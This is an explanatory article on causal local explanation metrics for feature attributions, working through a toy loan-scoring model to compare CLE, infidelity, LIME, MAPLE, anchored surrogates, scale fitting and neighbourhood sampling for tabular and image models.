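# Causal Local Explanation Metrics: Testing Attributions by How Well They Predict a Model Near an Input

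## What the metric asks, and why it tests nearby inputs

Machine-learning models that score loan applications or label photographs are often too complicated for anyone to follow the arithmetic from input to output. Attribution methods partly address this by giving each input feature a number for a given prediction, which users read as how much that feature mattered. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

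A causal local explanation (CLE) metric is one way to check the numbers in an explanation. The evaluator changes the input slightly, uses the explanation to predict the model's new output, and compares that prediction with the actual output. A smaller average error means a better explanation. The name and definition come from *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018).

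### A loan score and its explanation

Take an imaginary lender whose model computes a credit score from three features: yearly income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years at the current address. Write g for the model and x for the applicant's three values. Suppose that

g(x) = 40 + 2·income − 3·debt,

so that the address has no effect at all. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and four years at the same address gets 40 + 60 − 24 = 76. No real lender's model is this simple, and an outside evaluator would usually see only the outputs. With the formula in view, though, anyone can check an explanation by hand.

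An attribution for this applicant is a vector s with one score per feature. The vector s = (2, −3, 0) fits the model exactly. We can use it to build a local explanation, which Plumb and colleagues define as an interpretable function that approximates the model well in a neighbourhood of x. They call a function interpretable if a person could carry out the calculation in reasonable time and put each step into words. Here the function starts from 76, adds 2 for each extra thousand of income, and subtracts 3 for each extra thousand of debt.

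A neighbour is an input x' = x + d, where the displacement d is small. The neighbourhood is the probability distribution from which the evaluator draws neighbours. For the lender, each of the three features goes up or down by one unit, which gives eight equally likely neighbours. One of them has an income of 31, a debt of 7 and five years at the address. The explanation predicts 76 + 2 + 3 = 81 for this neighbour, and the model also returns 81.

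*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that a user can read an attribution in more than one way: as a forecast of how the output moves when a feature moves, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the top few. A CLE metric tests the first reading, which treats the scores as rates of change. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) adopts this reading when explaining a house-price model with LIME, a method that fits a linear function to the model's outputs around one input. The paper reads each coefficient as an estimate of how much the predicted price would change if that feature rose by one. Many other attribution methods divide among the features the difference between the model's output at x and its output at a reference input. Their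 scores are shares of a total, so an evaluator has to convert them before using them to predict anything.

### Correct, stable, plausible

*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three things that people want from an explanation and easily confuse. Correctness, which other papers call fidelity or faithfulness, is how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour. Stability, or continuity, is how similar a method's explanations are for similar inputs. Plausibility is how credible the explanation is to the person who reads it.

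Plausibility and stability don't guarantee correctness, as the lender example shows. A loan officer who thinks that settled people repay their loans may well prefer the attribution (2, 0, 3), which credits income and years at the address, to the correct one. That attribution is plausible but wrong, because the model never uses the address. Conversely, if the model had learned to use the applicant's postcode, a correct explanation would give the postcode a large score, and the officer would find it absurd. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue more generally that when a model's decision is biased, a correct method will probably produce implausible explanations. A method that returns (1, 1, 1) for every applicant is perfectly stable but conveys nothing about the model.

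This is why judging an explanation by whether it seems right is a poor test. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unexpected result may come from a faulty explanation or a faulty model, and that a person cannot confidently tell which. The review sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Of these, 18 aim directly at fidelity, more than at any other property, yet the review found no generally accepted way to measure it. In lending, the accuracy of explanations is also a legal matter. US rules require a creditor who refuses a loan to state the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, so it is not enough that they sound right to a loan officer.

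A CLE metric measures only correctness under the rate-of-change reading. Shanklin and colleagues compare a criterion of the same family, the squared gap between predicted and actual output changes, with two others. One deletes the top features and measures how far the output falls, and the other keeps only the top features and measures how well the output is preserved. For each pair of criteria, they construct cases in which the two rank explanations in opposite order. A good CLE score is therefore evidence that the attribution predicts small changes, but it doesn't establish that the top-scored features alone would support the decision.

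### The 2018 definition

In the notation of Plumb and colleagues, pred is the model, exp_x is the explanation generated at x, and p_x is a distribution centred on x. The metric is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;x'\sim p_x}\big[\,\text{loss}(\text{exp}_x(x'),\ \text{pred}(x'))\,\big].$$

To estimate the metric, an evaluator picks an input x, generates the explanation once at x, and draws a neighbour x' from p_x. The evaluator then computes the explanation's value at x', runs the model on x', and records the loss, which measures the distance between the two numbers, such as their squared difference. The score is the average loss over many neighbours and many inputs.

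The metric applies exp_x, the explanation made for the original input x, to a nearby input x' without refitting it. It therefore tests whether an explanation generalises to inputs near the one it was made for. The published formula averages over both x and x', so it grades an explanation method across a set of predictions. Holding x fixed and averaging over x' only grades a single explanation.

Before 2018, Plumb and colleagues write, the standard evaluation was

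$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{loss}(\text{exp}_x(x),\ \text{pred}(x))\,\big],$$

which compares explanation and model at x itself and nowhere else. In the 2019 paper Plumb and colleagues call this test point-fidelity, and they call the test on neighbours neighborhood-fidelity. The first is the special case of the second in which the neighbourhood shrinks to the single point x.

### An explanation that passes at x and explains nothing

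The argument against stopping at x is a counterexample in one line. Let the explanation be

exp_x(x') = 0·x' + pred(x).

An explanation can have a coefficient of zero for every feature and a constant term equal to the model's output at x. Its loss at x is zero, because it gives pred(x) there. It also gives pred(x) at every neighbour x', so its error there is the full change in the model's output between x and x', which has no limit. Plumb and colleagues attribute the fault to the constant term, which has absorbed all the active effects, meaning the features that would shift the output if someone perturbed them. Those features should have had coefficients of their own. The user already knew what the model predicted and learns nothing about why.

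For the loan applicant, this explanation gives 76 however the inputs change. The table compares it with the correct attribution and the one the loan officer liked. Each explanation's constant is chosen so that it gives 76 at x.

| Scores for income, debt, address | Squared error at x | Mean squared error over the eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −3, 0), correct | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0), constant | 0 | 13 |
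| (2, 0, 3), plausible but wrong | 0 | 18 |

The 13 is 2² + 3², the sum of the squares of the two effects that the constant explanation leaves out. If both of the model's slopes were ten times larger, it would be 1,300, while the error at x would still be zero. In this sense the performance can be "arbitrarily bad". The last row shows that a false reason can score worse than no reason under this metric, because the officer's favourite explanation misses the effect of debt and adds an effect of the address that does not exist.

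A linear explanation with any coefficients passes the test at x if its constant is set so that the function gives pred(x) there. The test therefore cannot distinguish between attributions for explanations of this kind, even when one is empty, with every coefficient equal to zero. The test has some use when a method fits a line to many nearby points without forcing it through the model's output at x, because it can catch a line that gets the prediction at x wrong. Even then, it checks only one value and none of the slopes.

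Plumb and colleagues remarked in 2019 that earlier papers had evaluated explanations only at x, and for completeness they reported results both at x and on its neighbours. Testing on neighbours is now common. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares the explanation with the model on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on perturbed samples around the input and treats stability as a separate quantity.

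### In what sense the test is causal

A good local explanation answers a question about what would happen if something were different, which Plumb and colleagues call a causal question. Such questions are usually hard to answer because nobody can rerun an applicant's year with a smaller debt. With a model it is easy, since an evaluator can change the debt from 8 to 7, keep income and address the same, and read the new output, 79. They argue that the explanation concerns structure in the model's response rather than in the data, and that the evaluator can manipulate the model's input freely.

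Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the clearest account of this sense of the word. They distinguish the true feature of a person or object from the value someone enters into the algorithm. An intervention changes only the entered value. The entered values cause the output, as inputs to any technical system do, so one needs no view about how income, debt and default influence each other outside the computer.

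Setting an input's value differs from observing it. If a model returns the first of two binary inputs and ignores the second, and the two always agree in the data, someone who observes a 1 in the second input can infer that the output is 1. Setting the second input to 1, however, does not change the output. This difference affects Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide credit among contributors. When both inputs equal 1, the ignored input gets a credit of 1/4 if the calculation conditions on observed values, and zero if it intervenes. A CLE metric uses intervention. Because the evaluator sets the inputs, any nonzero score for a feature that the model ignores counts as error, provided the neighbourhood varies that feature.

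Whether a user wants that depends on the purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example for each answer. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on data from a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values, and reset up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages. Using the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. Because they measured the model's own output, this result favours interventional values for explaining the model but is little evidence of what would help a borrower repay. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and tested which ranking better recovered those 40. The observational values did better with a sparse linear model, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the model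 had happened to drop.

A low CLE score is therefore not evidence about the world the data describe. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple surrogates that closely matched a neural network but in several cases predicted the real outcome worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) likewise warns that changing a feature and seeing the prediction change does not generally reveal a real-world cause, and it works out conditions under which it would. The −3 for debt supports the claim that, near this applicant, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score from the lender's model by three points, but not the claim that debt makes people default.

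### Why the score is hard to read

Most of the literature after 2018 addresses the problem that the score depends on both the explanation and the model's behaviour near x. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but deducts 20 points as soon as debt exceeds 8.5. The applicant still gets 76, and (2, −3, 0) still gives the exact slopes at x. But four of the eight neighbours have a debt of 9, so the explanation's prediction is off by 20 points for each of them, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 200. No linear explanation that gives 76 at x can bring it below 100. If both of the first lender's slopes are instead divided by ten, the error of the constant explanation falls from 13 to 0.13, though the explanation is no more informative than before. Xu-Darme and colleagues object that the metric ignores the model's possible instability around the input. A high score may mean that the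 explanation is bad or that no explanation of that form could fit the model, and a low score may mean only that the model's output barely changes near x.

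## Turning feature scores into a prediction

Computing a CLE score requires a function that returns a number for every neighbour. Some explanation methods output such a function. Others, including most of those people use on images, output only a list of feature scores, so the evaluator has to decide how to build a prediction from them. A careless choice can make a correct explanation score far worse than an empty one.

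### Methods that return a function

LIME fits its linear function to randomly drawn inputs around x, gives the closer ones more weight, and allows only a few nonzero coefficients.

MAPLE, which Plumb and colleagues introduced in the same 2018 paper as the CLE metric, also fits a linear function but selects neighbours differently. It trains a random forest on the model's predictions. Each decision tree in the forest sorts inputs into groups called leaves. A training point gets a large weight if many trees put it in the same leaf as x, and MAPLE uses these weights in a linear regression. It keeps only the features that matter most at the trees' first splits, and chooses how many to keep by testing accuracy on held-out data. Trees tend to split where the model's output jumps, so when x is near a jump, its neighbours come mostly from the same side as x.

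Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) write both methods as versions of one fitting problem. The method looks for coefficients w that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_x(z_i)\,\big(g(z_i)-w\cdot z_i\big)^2+\psi(w),$$

where the z_i are m sampled inputs, φ_x gives each one a weight, and ψ penalises complicated explanations. One entry of each z_i is always 1, so one coefficient acts as an intercept. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fits the same template, but its weights come from game theory and its samples switch whole groups of features off instead of staying close to x.

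Apart from the weights and the penalty, the sum is the squared-error CLE score of w on the sampled points. LIME and MAPLE therefore come close to minimising the same quantity that the metric measures. This is reasonable, since they are designed to predict the model near an input, but it gives them an advantage over methods with other goals.

### A surrogate for everything else

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with one number per pixel. It has no intercept and makes no prediction about a changed image. Xu-Darme and colleagues turn it into a function with what this report calls the anchored surrogate:

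$$E(x') = g(x) + s\cdot(x'-x).$$

The surrogate starts with the model's output at x and adds each feature's score times the change in that feature. At x no feature has changed, so E(x) = g(x) for any scores s, and comparing the surrogate with the model at other inputs tests only the scores.

Xu-Darme and colleagues motivate the linear form by the structure of the networks they study. Many image classifiers consist of ReLU units, which pass their input on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as a change to the image switches no unit on or off, the network only multiplies and adds with fixed weights, so its output is exactly linear in the pixels. Within such a region

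g(x') = g(x) + ∇g(x)·(x' − x),

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, the vector of the model's slopes at x. An anchored surrogate built from the gradient makes no error until the displacement crosses into another region.

This argument justifies the surrogate for gradients, but not obviously for other maps. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a saliency map as giving the relative importance of each pixel. That determines at most the ratios between scores, but the formula treats every score as a slope, in units of output per unit of input.

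### Infidelity is the same measurement

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that looks different from CLE. (The sensitivity in the title concerns stability.) They call it infidelity. With I for a random perturbation that the evaluator subtracts from the input, and Φ for the attribution, it is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\Phi-(g(x)-g(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

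The first term is the output change that the attribution predicts, the second is the actual change, and infidelity is the average squared difference between them. Yeh and colleagues note that infidelity evaluates how well an explanation captures differences between the model's values, rather than the values themselves, as the metric of Plumb and colleagues does.

For anchored surrogates the contrast disappears, as a short derivation shows. Write Δ = g(x + d) − g(x) for the actual output change. The surrogate's error at the neighbour x + d is

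g(x) + s·d − g(x + d) = s·d − Δ.

The g(x) term cancels with the g(x) inside Δ, so the error in the predicted value equals the error in the predicted change. Setting I = −d and Φ = s in the definition of infidelity gives the same expression with its sign reversed, and squaring removes the sign. CLE with an anchored surrogate and squared loss is therefore the same as infidelity if the perturbations I have the distribution of −d.

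In practice, Yeh and colleagues mostly consider large perturbations, such as replacing the whole input with a blank baseline, whereas a CLE evaluator stays near x. Xu-Darme and colleagues differ from CLE by averaging the absolute error rather than its square. The error at each neighbour is the same, but squaring gives more weight to a few large errors, so the two averages can rank explanations differently.

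### What a free intercept buys

The contrast between values and changes does matter for LIME and MAPLE, because nothing forces their fitted functions through g(x). Suppose that the surrogate is g(x) + b + s·d, where b is the amount by which it misses the model's output at x. Its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s\cdot d-\Delta)^2\big]+2b\,\mathbb{E}[s\cdot d-\Delta]+b^2.$$

The first term is the infidelity of s. The sum of the other two terms is lowest when b = E[Δ − s·d], the average amount by which the anchored surrogate falls short, and this choice of b lowers the score by b². So a method with a free intercept can lower its CLE score by using a surrogate that doesn't match the model's prediction at the input being explained.

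For the lender that deducts 20 points once debt exceeds 8.5, no anchored linear surrogate can have an error below 100. An ordinary regression on the eight neighbours, with the intercept left free, returns a starting value of 66 and scores of (2, −13, 0). This function predicts all eight outputs exactly, so its CLE score is 0. But it gives the applicant 66 points, ten fewer than the model does, and its debt effect of −13 combines the real slope of −3 with part of the jump.

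Koriche and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets, recoded the features as −1 or +1, and explained ten predictions per dataset, for 160 tasks in total. All methods used the same 5,000 neighbours, each with about a quarter of the features flipped. LIME missed the model's output at x in all 160 tasks. Its average miss ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset, with outputs on a scale from −1 to 1. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the miss was larger than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. MAPLE missed in 84% of tasks. Medical charges was the only dataset on which it never missed, and there it had collapsed to a constant with no feature effects. This is the empty explanation from the 2018 counterexample, now produced by a working method, and its error was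 about ten times that of the other methods.

Larger gaps between LIME's prediction at x and the model's output g(x) also went with better scores relative to an explanation without such a gap. Koriche and colleagues used an exact solver to search for the best five-coefficient linear explanation that must equal g(x) at x, and compared LIME with it. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, LIME's average error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the constrained explanation. Across tasks, LIME's relative advantage correlated with the size of its gap at x (r = 0.92) and vanished when the gap was small. In 56 tasks, LIME did worse than the constrained explanation, even though LIME didn't have to match g(x).

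Koriche and colleagues conclude that LIME's advantage is an artefact of the missing constraint. This is hard to dispute where the solver proved its answer optimal, because only an explanation that breaks a constraint could do better, and LIME satisfied all the others. The solver proved optimality on all ten datasets with at most 69 recoded features, but on only two of the 60 tasks from larger datasets. For the larger datasets, the conclusion therefore depends on the correlation.

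They also measured how far the model's output strays from g(x) among inputs that cannot be distinguished from x using the explanation. LIME did worse on this measure on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Their own methods target this measure, which makes the reversal less surprising. Still, on Nomao LIME had the lower prediction error of the two (0.190 against 0.227) but nearly twice the error on this measure (0.405 against 0.225).

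An anchored surrogate built from a saliency map must equal g(x) at x, but LIME with its own intercept need not, so their CLE scores are not directly comparable. An evaluator can make them comparable by keeping LIME's slopes and changing its intercept so that it also equals g(x) at x.

### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Once the evaluator has chosen the perturbations, one can ask which attribution would score best. Yeh and colleagues answer this in their Proposition 2.1:

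$$\Phi^*=\Big(\int II^{\top}d\mu_I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\int II^{\top}\,\mathrm{IG}(g,x,I)\,d\mu_I\Big).$$

Here μ_I is the distribution of the perturbations, and IG is the model's gradient averaged along the straight line from x − I to x. Yeh and colleagues interpret the formula as a kind of smoothing that combines many of these averaged gradients into one attribution.

There is a plainer way to see it. The product of I with the averaged gradient is exactly the output change along the line, so in terms of displacements the formula becomes

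$$s^*=\big(\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[d\,\Delta].$$

This is the standard least-squares solution for regressing output changes on displacements with no intercept, so the best attribution is the set of coefficients from a linear fit through g(x). The formula requires E[dd^⊤] to be invertible, which means the perturbations must vary in every direction; otherwise, some scores would go untested.

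For the lender without the debt threshold, the regression returns the true slopes, (2, −3, 0), with an error of 0. For the lender with the threshold, it returns (2, −13, 0), with an error of 100. The gradient at x is still (2, −3, 0), but its error is 200. The regression has the lower error even though −13 is not the model's slope for debt at x, because the neighbourhood is large enough to include points on both sides of the threshold, where the model's output jumps.

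Yeh and colleagues prove that when each perturbation changes one coordinate by a small amount ε, the best attribution approaches the gradient as ε goes to zero. This follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative, because a score that predicts the change in the model's output without error must equal that change divided by ε. Other perturbations lead to other familiar methods.

| What the perturbation does | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
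|---|---|
| Nudges one feature by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| Sets one feature to zero | Occlusion scores (the output drop when one feature goes), divided by the feature's value |
| Sets random groups of features to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values, divided by the feature's value |
| Moves all features to one fixed baseline | Any attribution whose predicted contributions add up to the total change |

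The last row shows why perturbations need variety. For the lender without the threshold, moving all three features to zero lowers the score from 76 to 40. The attribution (0, 0, 9) assigns all 36 points to four years at the same address. The model ignores the address, yet the attribution's infidelity for this perturbation is zero. On the eight neighbours, its error is 94.

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the size of the step determines which explanation predicts better. Their model has two features, a and b, and its output follows a alone in some stripes of the input space and b alone in the stripes between them. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears not to matter. Yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. An average of gradients over a very wide region is close to (0.5, 0.5) and correctly predicts this rise of 2. If b rises by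 only 0.05, however, the output does not change, as the gradient predicts, while the average wrongly predicts a small rise.

Their experiments show the same dependence. On handwritten digits, with perturbations towards a noisy blank image, the attribution they had optimised for those perturbations had an infidelity of 0.51, against 4.12 for the plain gradient and 2.75 for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline. With perturbations that blank out square patches, the attribution optimised for patches scored 0.46 and KernelSHAP 1.20. When the perturbations followed the Shapley weighting instead, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues say that such wins are to be expected. So a ranking by infidelity, or by CLE, holds for one choice of perturbation, and that choice partly determines which method ranks first.

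That is tolerable if the perturbation matches what the user wants to know. In a study with 16 people, Yeh and colleagues showed pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and asked which half the model relied on. People were right 88% of the time with the optimised attribution, and 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with gradients, smoothed gradients and Integrated Gradients. But the optimised attribution came from removing the left or right half of the picture, which matched the question people were asked. The study is good evidence for fitting the perturbation to the question, but weaker evidence that low infidelity helps people in general.

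### Slopes and contributions

The anchored surrogate multiplies each score by a displacement, so its predictions make sense only if the scores are slopes, as gradients are. Integrated Gradients in its usual form has already multiplied the averaged slope by the difference between the input and the baseline, so its scores are contributions in units of output. Shapley values are also contributions in units of output.

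For the lender without the threshold and a baseline of zero, both methods give (60, −24, 0). Income contributes 2 × 30 and debt contributes −3 × 8, which together account for the 36-point difference between the baseline score of 40 and the input's score of 76. These scores are correct as contributions, but the anchored surrogate treats them as slopes, so it predicts that another thousand of income adds 60 points instead of 2. Its mean squared error over the eight neighbours is 58² + 21² = 3,805, compared with 13 for the empty explanation.

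Dividing each contribution by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers (2, −3, 0). For a curved model, this gives the average slope over the whole path from the baseline, which can differ from the slope near x. The division fails for a feature that is already at its baseline. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives an applicant with no debt a debt contribution of zero, however steeply the model's output falls as debt rises, and dividing zero by zero can't recover the −3. Black pixels have the same problem when the baseline is black.

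Captum's *Metrics*, which documents the evaluation functions in a PyTorch attribution library, describes a conversion that adjusts the perturbation instead of the scores. For contributions, the library divides the perturbation by the distance from the baseline, so that the attribution predicts what share of each contribution disappears. For slopes, it leaves the perturbation unchanged. The user must specify the kind of score, and a wrong setting still produces a number without any visible error. Yeh and colleagues recommend against comparing slopes with contributions.

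Grad-CAM fits neither description. It builds a coarse heat map from a convolutional layer of an image network and enlarges it to the size of the input image. Captum lists it among the methods to treat as slopes because it doesn't multiply by the input. But a heat-map value of 0.8 doesn't mean that brightening the pixel by one unit raises the output by 0.8. The map's scale is arbitrary, and doubling every value wouldn't change how it looks to a user.

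### Fitting one scale factor

Suppose a method returns (20, −30, 0) for the lender without the threshold. The order, signs and proportions of the scores are right, but the scale is ten times too large. The errors are 18 per unit of income and 27 per unit of debt, and the mean squared error is 18² + 27² = 1,053. In general, multiplying the correct scores by c gives a mean squared error of 13(c − 1)², so any factor above 2 makes the explanation score worse than the empty one.

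In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues dealt with this by scaling each explanation optimally before scoring it. The evaluator multiplies all the scores by one number β, which is the value that makes the squared error smallest:

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s\cdot d)\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[(s\cdot d)^2]}.$$

For (20, −30, 0) this gives β = 0.1 and an error of zero. Substituting β into the squared error shows what the scaled score measures:

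$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\,(1-r^2),\qquad r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s\cdot d)\,\Delta]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s\cdot d)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}}.$$

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual changes, computed without subtracting their means, so the scaled score depends on the pattern of the attribution but not its size. Scaling therefore reintroduces a correlation. Infidelity grew out of a measure by Ancona and colleagues that used one, and Yeh and colleagues replaced it with a squared error partly because squared error is easier to optimise.

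The remedy has costs, which the lender without the threshold makes visible.

| Scores for income, debt, address | Error as given | Error after fitting β |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −3, 0), correct | 0 | 0 |
| (20, −30, 0), ten times too large | 1,053 | 0 |
| (−2, 3, 0), every sign reversed | 52 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0), empty | 13 | 13 |
| (2, 0, 3), plausible but wrong | 18 | 11.8 |
| (60, −24, 0), contributions | 3,805 | 4.2 |

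The reversed attribution is the most worrying row. An applicant who read it would conclude that more debt raises the score, yet it gets a perfect result because the best β is −1. An evaluator could rule this out by requiring β to be positive, but Captum's source code contains no such requirement. Scaling also removes the penalty for a false reason, because β = 0 is always available and so no attribution can do worse than the empty one. The loan officer's favourite moves from behind the empty explanation to slightly ahead of it. A single factor also cannot correct contributions, because each feature needs its own divisor. Because the evaluator fits β separately for each input, the scaled score cannot show when a method's numbers are ten times larger for one applicant than for the next.

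Fitting the scaling factor β is still much better than not fitting it for a Grad-CAM map, whose scale has no meaning. For gradients or LIME coefficients, however, it discards the size of the output change, which the explanation was supposed to get right. Captum makes the scaling optional through a setting called `normalize`, which is off by default, while InterpretDL and attribench fit β as part of the infidelity calculation. Infidelity values from Captum's default settings are therefore not comparable with values from those two libraries or with those Yeh and colleagues published.

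## Choosing and sampling the neighbourhood

The eight neighbours of the loan applicant came from moving every feature by one unit. This treats $1,000 of income and one year at the address as equal steps. If income were recorded in single dollars, the same rule would change it by only one dollar, making the test much milder. Evaluators therefore usually rescale the features first, commonly by dividing each by its standard deviation in the data. They still have to choose how far from x to test, and in which directions.

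### Gaussian noise and the number of features

For the first CLE experiments, Plumb and colleagues used Gaussian noise. They took eight datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, and rescaled every variable to mean 0 and variance 1. For each test input they drew five neighbours by adding independent noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to every feature. (Their notation, N(x, σI), would normally make σ the variance, but they give the width of a 95% interval as 4σ, which fits a standard deviation.)

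Each feature then typically moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, but the neighbour as a whole moves farther. Each of the p features adds σ² on average to the squared distance from x, so a typical distance is σ√p, which is 0.28 for the datasets with 8 features and 1.0 for those with 103. The distances vary little, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2, or 0.07, for any p. With 103 features, almost every neighbour is between 0.8 and 1.2 from x, so the evaluator tests a thin shell around x and leaves the space inside it untested.

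The model was a support vector regressor, which fits a smooth, curved function at its usual settings. The table shows the root mean squared error of the two explanation methods at σ = 0.1, and which method did significantly better when Plumb and colleagues repeated the test at σ = 0.25.

| Dataset | Features | Typical displacement at σ = 0.1 | LIME error | MAPLE error | Better at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
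| Autompgs | 8 | 0.28 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.28 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.35 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.35 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Day | 15 | 0.39 | 0.242 | 0.170 | no significant difference reported |
| Music | 70 | 0.84 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 1.0 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
| Crimes | 103 | 1.0 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

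At σ = 0.1, MAPLE had the lower error on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not significant. At σ = 0.25, LIME had the lower error on the three datasets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues discount those results because they consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. At that σ, the 95% interval for one feature covers about a sixth of its usual range, and the chance that at least one feature falls outside its interval rises from 34% with 8 features to over 99% with 103.

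That argument has some force, but whether the neighbourhood is large depends on what it is compared with. After rescaling, two data points picked at random are typically √(2p) apart. A neighbour's distance from x is σ/√2 times that distance, regardless of the number of features, or 7% of it at σ = 0.1 and 18% at σ = 0.25. Relative to the spread of the data, the neighbourhood is therefore no larger for Crimes than for Housing. So the ranking of the two methods depended on a parameter that Plumb and colleagues set by judgement.

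### Why LIME did better farther out

The reversal is probably related to how LIME samples. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) reports that the LIME library drew its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, regardless of where x was. Only the samples' weights depended on their distance to x. A line fitted this way partly follows the model's overall trend, which should help it more in a wide neighbourhood than in a narrow one.

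Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 points forming two half-moons, then compared LIME's classifications with the forest's inside circles of growing radius around three inputs. LIME's classifications matched the forest's worst in the small circles and better in the large ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a local approximation.

They also averaged scores over whole test sets, setting the radius to 5% of the largest distance from x to any data point. LIME scored 0.89 on the half-moons and 0.67 on credit-card defaults, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving distant samples less weight raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.70. Their own method, which samples around the nearest point where the forest's decision changes, scored 0.97 and 0.85.

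These figures describe the library's defaults in 2018. AUC is also defined only where the circle contains both classes, which suits a method that samples at the boundary between them. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that an explanation that scores well at one radius will score at least as well at a smaller one.

### A uniform ball around an image

Xu-Darme and colleagues test explanations of an image classifier inside a ball, where every input within a distance ε of x is equally likely. For each image they do the following:

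1. Draw 50 points uniformly from the ball of radius ε = 250, measured in pixel values that run from 0 to 255.
2. Round every value to a whole number.
3. Clip values below 0 or above 255, so that the result is a valid image.

They describe the radius of 250 as roughly the distance covered by switching one pixel from white to black. Switching all three colour channels of a pixel gives a distance of 442, so the radius is closer to switching one channel, a distance of 255. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 channel values, and nearly all the volume of a ball in that many dimensions lies next to its surface, so practically every draw has a length very close to 250. Spread over the whole image, that is a tiny change of about 0.56 grey levels per channel (250/√196,608).

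Rounding matters at that size. The original values are whole numbers, so a change of less than half a level disappears, and a change between 0.5 and 1.5 levels becomes exactly one. The changes to individual channels are close to Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.56, so about 62% of them round to zero, 37% to one level and just under 1% to two. Rounding raises the average squared change from 0.32 to 0.40 and the length of the displacement from 250 to about 280, which puts the neighbours outside the ball they came from.

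Xu-Darme and colleagues write that the radius stays below 250 by construction, yet they report an average of 306 for uniform sampling. They average the distance to each image's farthest neighbour, but the distances are so similar that this hardly affects the result. By the estimate above, rounding explains 30 of the 56 excess units. Clipping can't explain the rest, because it only moves values back towards the original, and the paper gives no other reason. Either distance amounts to less than one grey level per channel, so the test still uses very small changes to the image. Anyone who repeats the experiment should measure the distances after rounding.

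### Following the gradient

A random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, including the gradient. A random displacement of length 250 typically moves only about 0.56 units along the gradient. To a first approximation, the model's output therefore changes about 440 times less than after a step of the same length straight down the gradient. Even if a classifier were very unstable close to x, 50 random neighbours would probably not reveal it.

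Adversarial sampling looks for that instability. The name comes from adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Xu-Darme and colleagues generate each neighbour in four steps:

1. Draw a target distance uniformly between 0 and 250.
2. Change three pixels of the image slightly and at random, so that different runs don't all end in the same place.
3. Compute the gradient of the model's output and subtract it from the image, which moves the image in the direction where the output falls fastest. Repeat.
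4. Keep the last image before the distance from the original exceeds the target, with its values rounded to whole numbers.

The reported radius, again the distance to the farthest of each image's 50 neighbours, averages 233, which is within the bound. Because the target distances are uniformly distributed, adversarial neighbours lie no more than about 125 from the original on average, less than half as far as the uniformly sampled ones. Any difference in scores between the two kinds of sampling therefore combines the effects of direction and distance.

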